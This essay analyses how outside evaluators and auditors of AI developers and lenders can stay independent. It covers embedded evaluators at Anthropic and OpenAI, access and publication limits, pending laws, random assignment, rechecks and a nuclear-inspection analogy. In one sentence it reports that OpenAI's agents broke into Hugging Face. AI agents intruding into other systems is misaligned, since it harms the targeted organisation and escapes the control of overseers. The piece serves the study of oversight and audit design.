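In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, which will let them watch training, talk to staff and follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys its models. A rival could learn much more about human oversight from an evaluator who attends the meeting about a large training run than from any index of automated tasks.

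The first evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now, but thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. The partnership is not exclusive, so Accenture may also work for other developers, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

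Accenture and Anthropic already had a joint business group, under a partnership announced in December 2025, when they announced the evaluation work. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that developers do not own or govern the evaluator, that the evaluator has no other significant commercial business with them, and that no payment depends on its findings.

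Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. The condition on payment is easier to meet, and may be too easy. A flat fee does not depend on the findings, but an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will choose which employees they meet and can withhold information for security or to protect intellectual property, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is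 suing OpenAI. This falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised, as thezvi also argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo may publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. These terms are especially important for human oversight. If an employee told Apollo that nobody had really debated a training run, there might be no record to confirm it, and Apollo then couldn't publish the claim unless OpenAI attested to it.

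Developers have also sought control over the reports. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide what they publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text. Evaluators may disclose that it made major redactions.

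Auditors may also have too little time. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before release, although under a voluntary standard for evaluators at least 20 are often necessary. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days at the company. If each worked eight hours a day, they had 144 hours on site, enough to read 8,640 items at one minute each. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents' judgment was significantly worse than human researchers'. The review-time bound therefore applies to auditors too, and a rival should ask how much of an audit people carried out.

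### What the law requires

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, so a company could later dismiss its evaluators without breaking the law.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The EU's AI Act requires an assessment for high-risk uses such as loan underwriting. Article 43 lets the provider of a credit-scoring system carry out this assessment itself, although Fortune (2026) describes it as external. A lender that builds its own model could therefore approve its own work.

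The FRONTIER Act, a US federal bill, would have outside experts judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to a commentary in Fortune (2026). California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report auditors' misconduct. SB 813, introduced in California the same year, proposed giving developers a defence in some lawsuits if a state-approved private body had certified their model. Neither California bill, as introduced, required developers to hire an auditor, and SB 813's legal defence could give them a reason to prefer a lenient certifier.

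### Which remedies would help

Assigning auditors at random removes the reward for being lenient if the client can't reject the choice. This would be easy to arrange for lenders, since many accounting firms could do the work. AI developers have far fewer possible evaluators. NPR quotes one estimate of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many experts have also worked with people at the companies they would examine. Random assignment would achieve little if the draw were among five evaluators who all hoped for jobs at the same developer.

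Pooled fees would stop a developer from punishing an evaluator by cutting its pay, but the developer could still deny it access. A law or contract should therefore also specify, before anyone knows who the evaluator will be, what the evaluator may see.

Rechecks and liability depend on each other. Suppose an auditor has N clients who pay equal fees. A harsh report costs it one client, while discovery of a false report costs it all of them. If q is the chance of discovery, honesty pays when

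qN ≥ 1

If rechecks discover 20 percent of false reports, an auditor with at least five clients can be expected to report honestly. An evaluator with one client would be deterred from false reporting only if discovery were certain. Few evaluators embedded in AI developers will have many clients, so this kind of liability may be weak where a rival wants it.

Even a large firm may not behave as the formula predicts. Enron provided less than 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a 1 percent chance of ruin should have been enough to keep Andersen honest. But the partner in charge of the Enron audit depended heavily on that one client, so penalties should also apply to the individuals who sign the audits.

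Gujarat had rules on auditor liability and rotation before the experiment. The board could disqualify an auditor for false reports, and no audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row. But the board considered the reports too unreliable to use, so its reviews were mostly a formality and the threat of disqualification was weak. Rotation did not help much either, because the next auditor also wanted factories to hire it.

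The board adopted random assignment and fixed fees across the state in 2015. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that, as of 2019, the board had not introduced the on-site rechecks. It suggests that the board may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have resisted. Without rechecks, nobody can easily tell whether the other two reforms still work. Two lenders that agree on an audit system should pay for the rechecks in advance, because each will be tempted to spend less on them later.

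### What an auditor of human oversight can measure

The colleges in Gujarat could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney a week or two after the auditor. Nobody can remeasure a reviewer's attention this way, but a second auditor can repeat the indirect tests of it, such as counting staff hours, comparing the log with outside records and planting errors.

Suppose an auditor reports that a lender's reviewers catch 90 percent of planted errors. A second auditor plants 30 similar errors, and the reviewers catch only 18. If the true rate were still 90 percent, a result this bad would occur about once in 65,000 tests. Either the first auditor was wrong or the reviewers have become less careful since. One recheck can't show which, but if the same auditor's figures are too high at ten lenders, bias or incompetence is a much more likely explanation than ten coincidences. There are only a handful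 of leading AI developers, so a regulator would need years to collect that many comparisons.

The auditor should attest to numbers that someone else can test, such as "Reviewers caught 27 of 30 planted errors, and spent a median of three minutes on each case", and leave out the word "meaningful". Whether a lender "maintains meaningful human oversight" is a matter of opinion, so a captured auditor could attest to it without ever having to defend a false figure.

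An evaluator embedded at an AI developer could compare the official list of who may launch a large training run with the permissions on the company's systems, then check who launched the last ten runs. This would show who had the authority to start each run, but not whether that person had relied on an AI system's recommendation, so the evaluator would still need to interview people the company hadn't selected.

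### Whether a rival would believe the report

A lender has little reason to trust an auditor that its rival chose and pays, even if the auditor is honest. It would have more confidence in one that examined both lenders by the same method. METR's work at four developers is a precedent for this. But Reuters reported that one measure under discussion to protect trade secrets would prevent evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but developers would have different evaluators, whose standards might differ.

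A secure computing environment could let an evaluator run agreed tests without taking confidential data away. Miles Brundage's institute AVERI supports this approach and took no payment for an audit involving Google DeepMind. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels. The lowest resembles the limited outside testing that developers already allow, while the highest is meant to withstand deliberate deception and be strong enough for a treaty between states. Two lenders might accept a middle level because a regulator can punish either of them, but rival states have no such regulator and would probably need the highest.

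Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends Argentine inspectors to Brazilian sites and Brazilian inspectors to Argentine ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency also inspects both countries. The joint agency makes use of the two countries' suspicion of each other, since inspectors from one have little reason to overlook a breach by the other. Secrecy remained a problem, and in 2004 Brazil argued with the international agency over how much of Brazil's centrifuges inspectors could see.

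The lenders could similarly agree to choose each other's auditors from a list kept by the regulator and pay the fees from a shared fund. An auditor chosen by a rival might exaggerate faults or pass on secrets, so the regulator should recheck the auditor's accusations as well as its approvals, and tell the rival only whether the lender passed.
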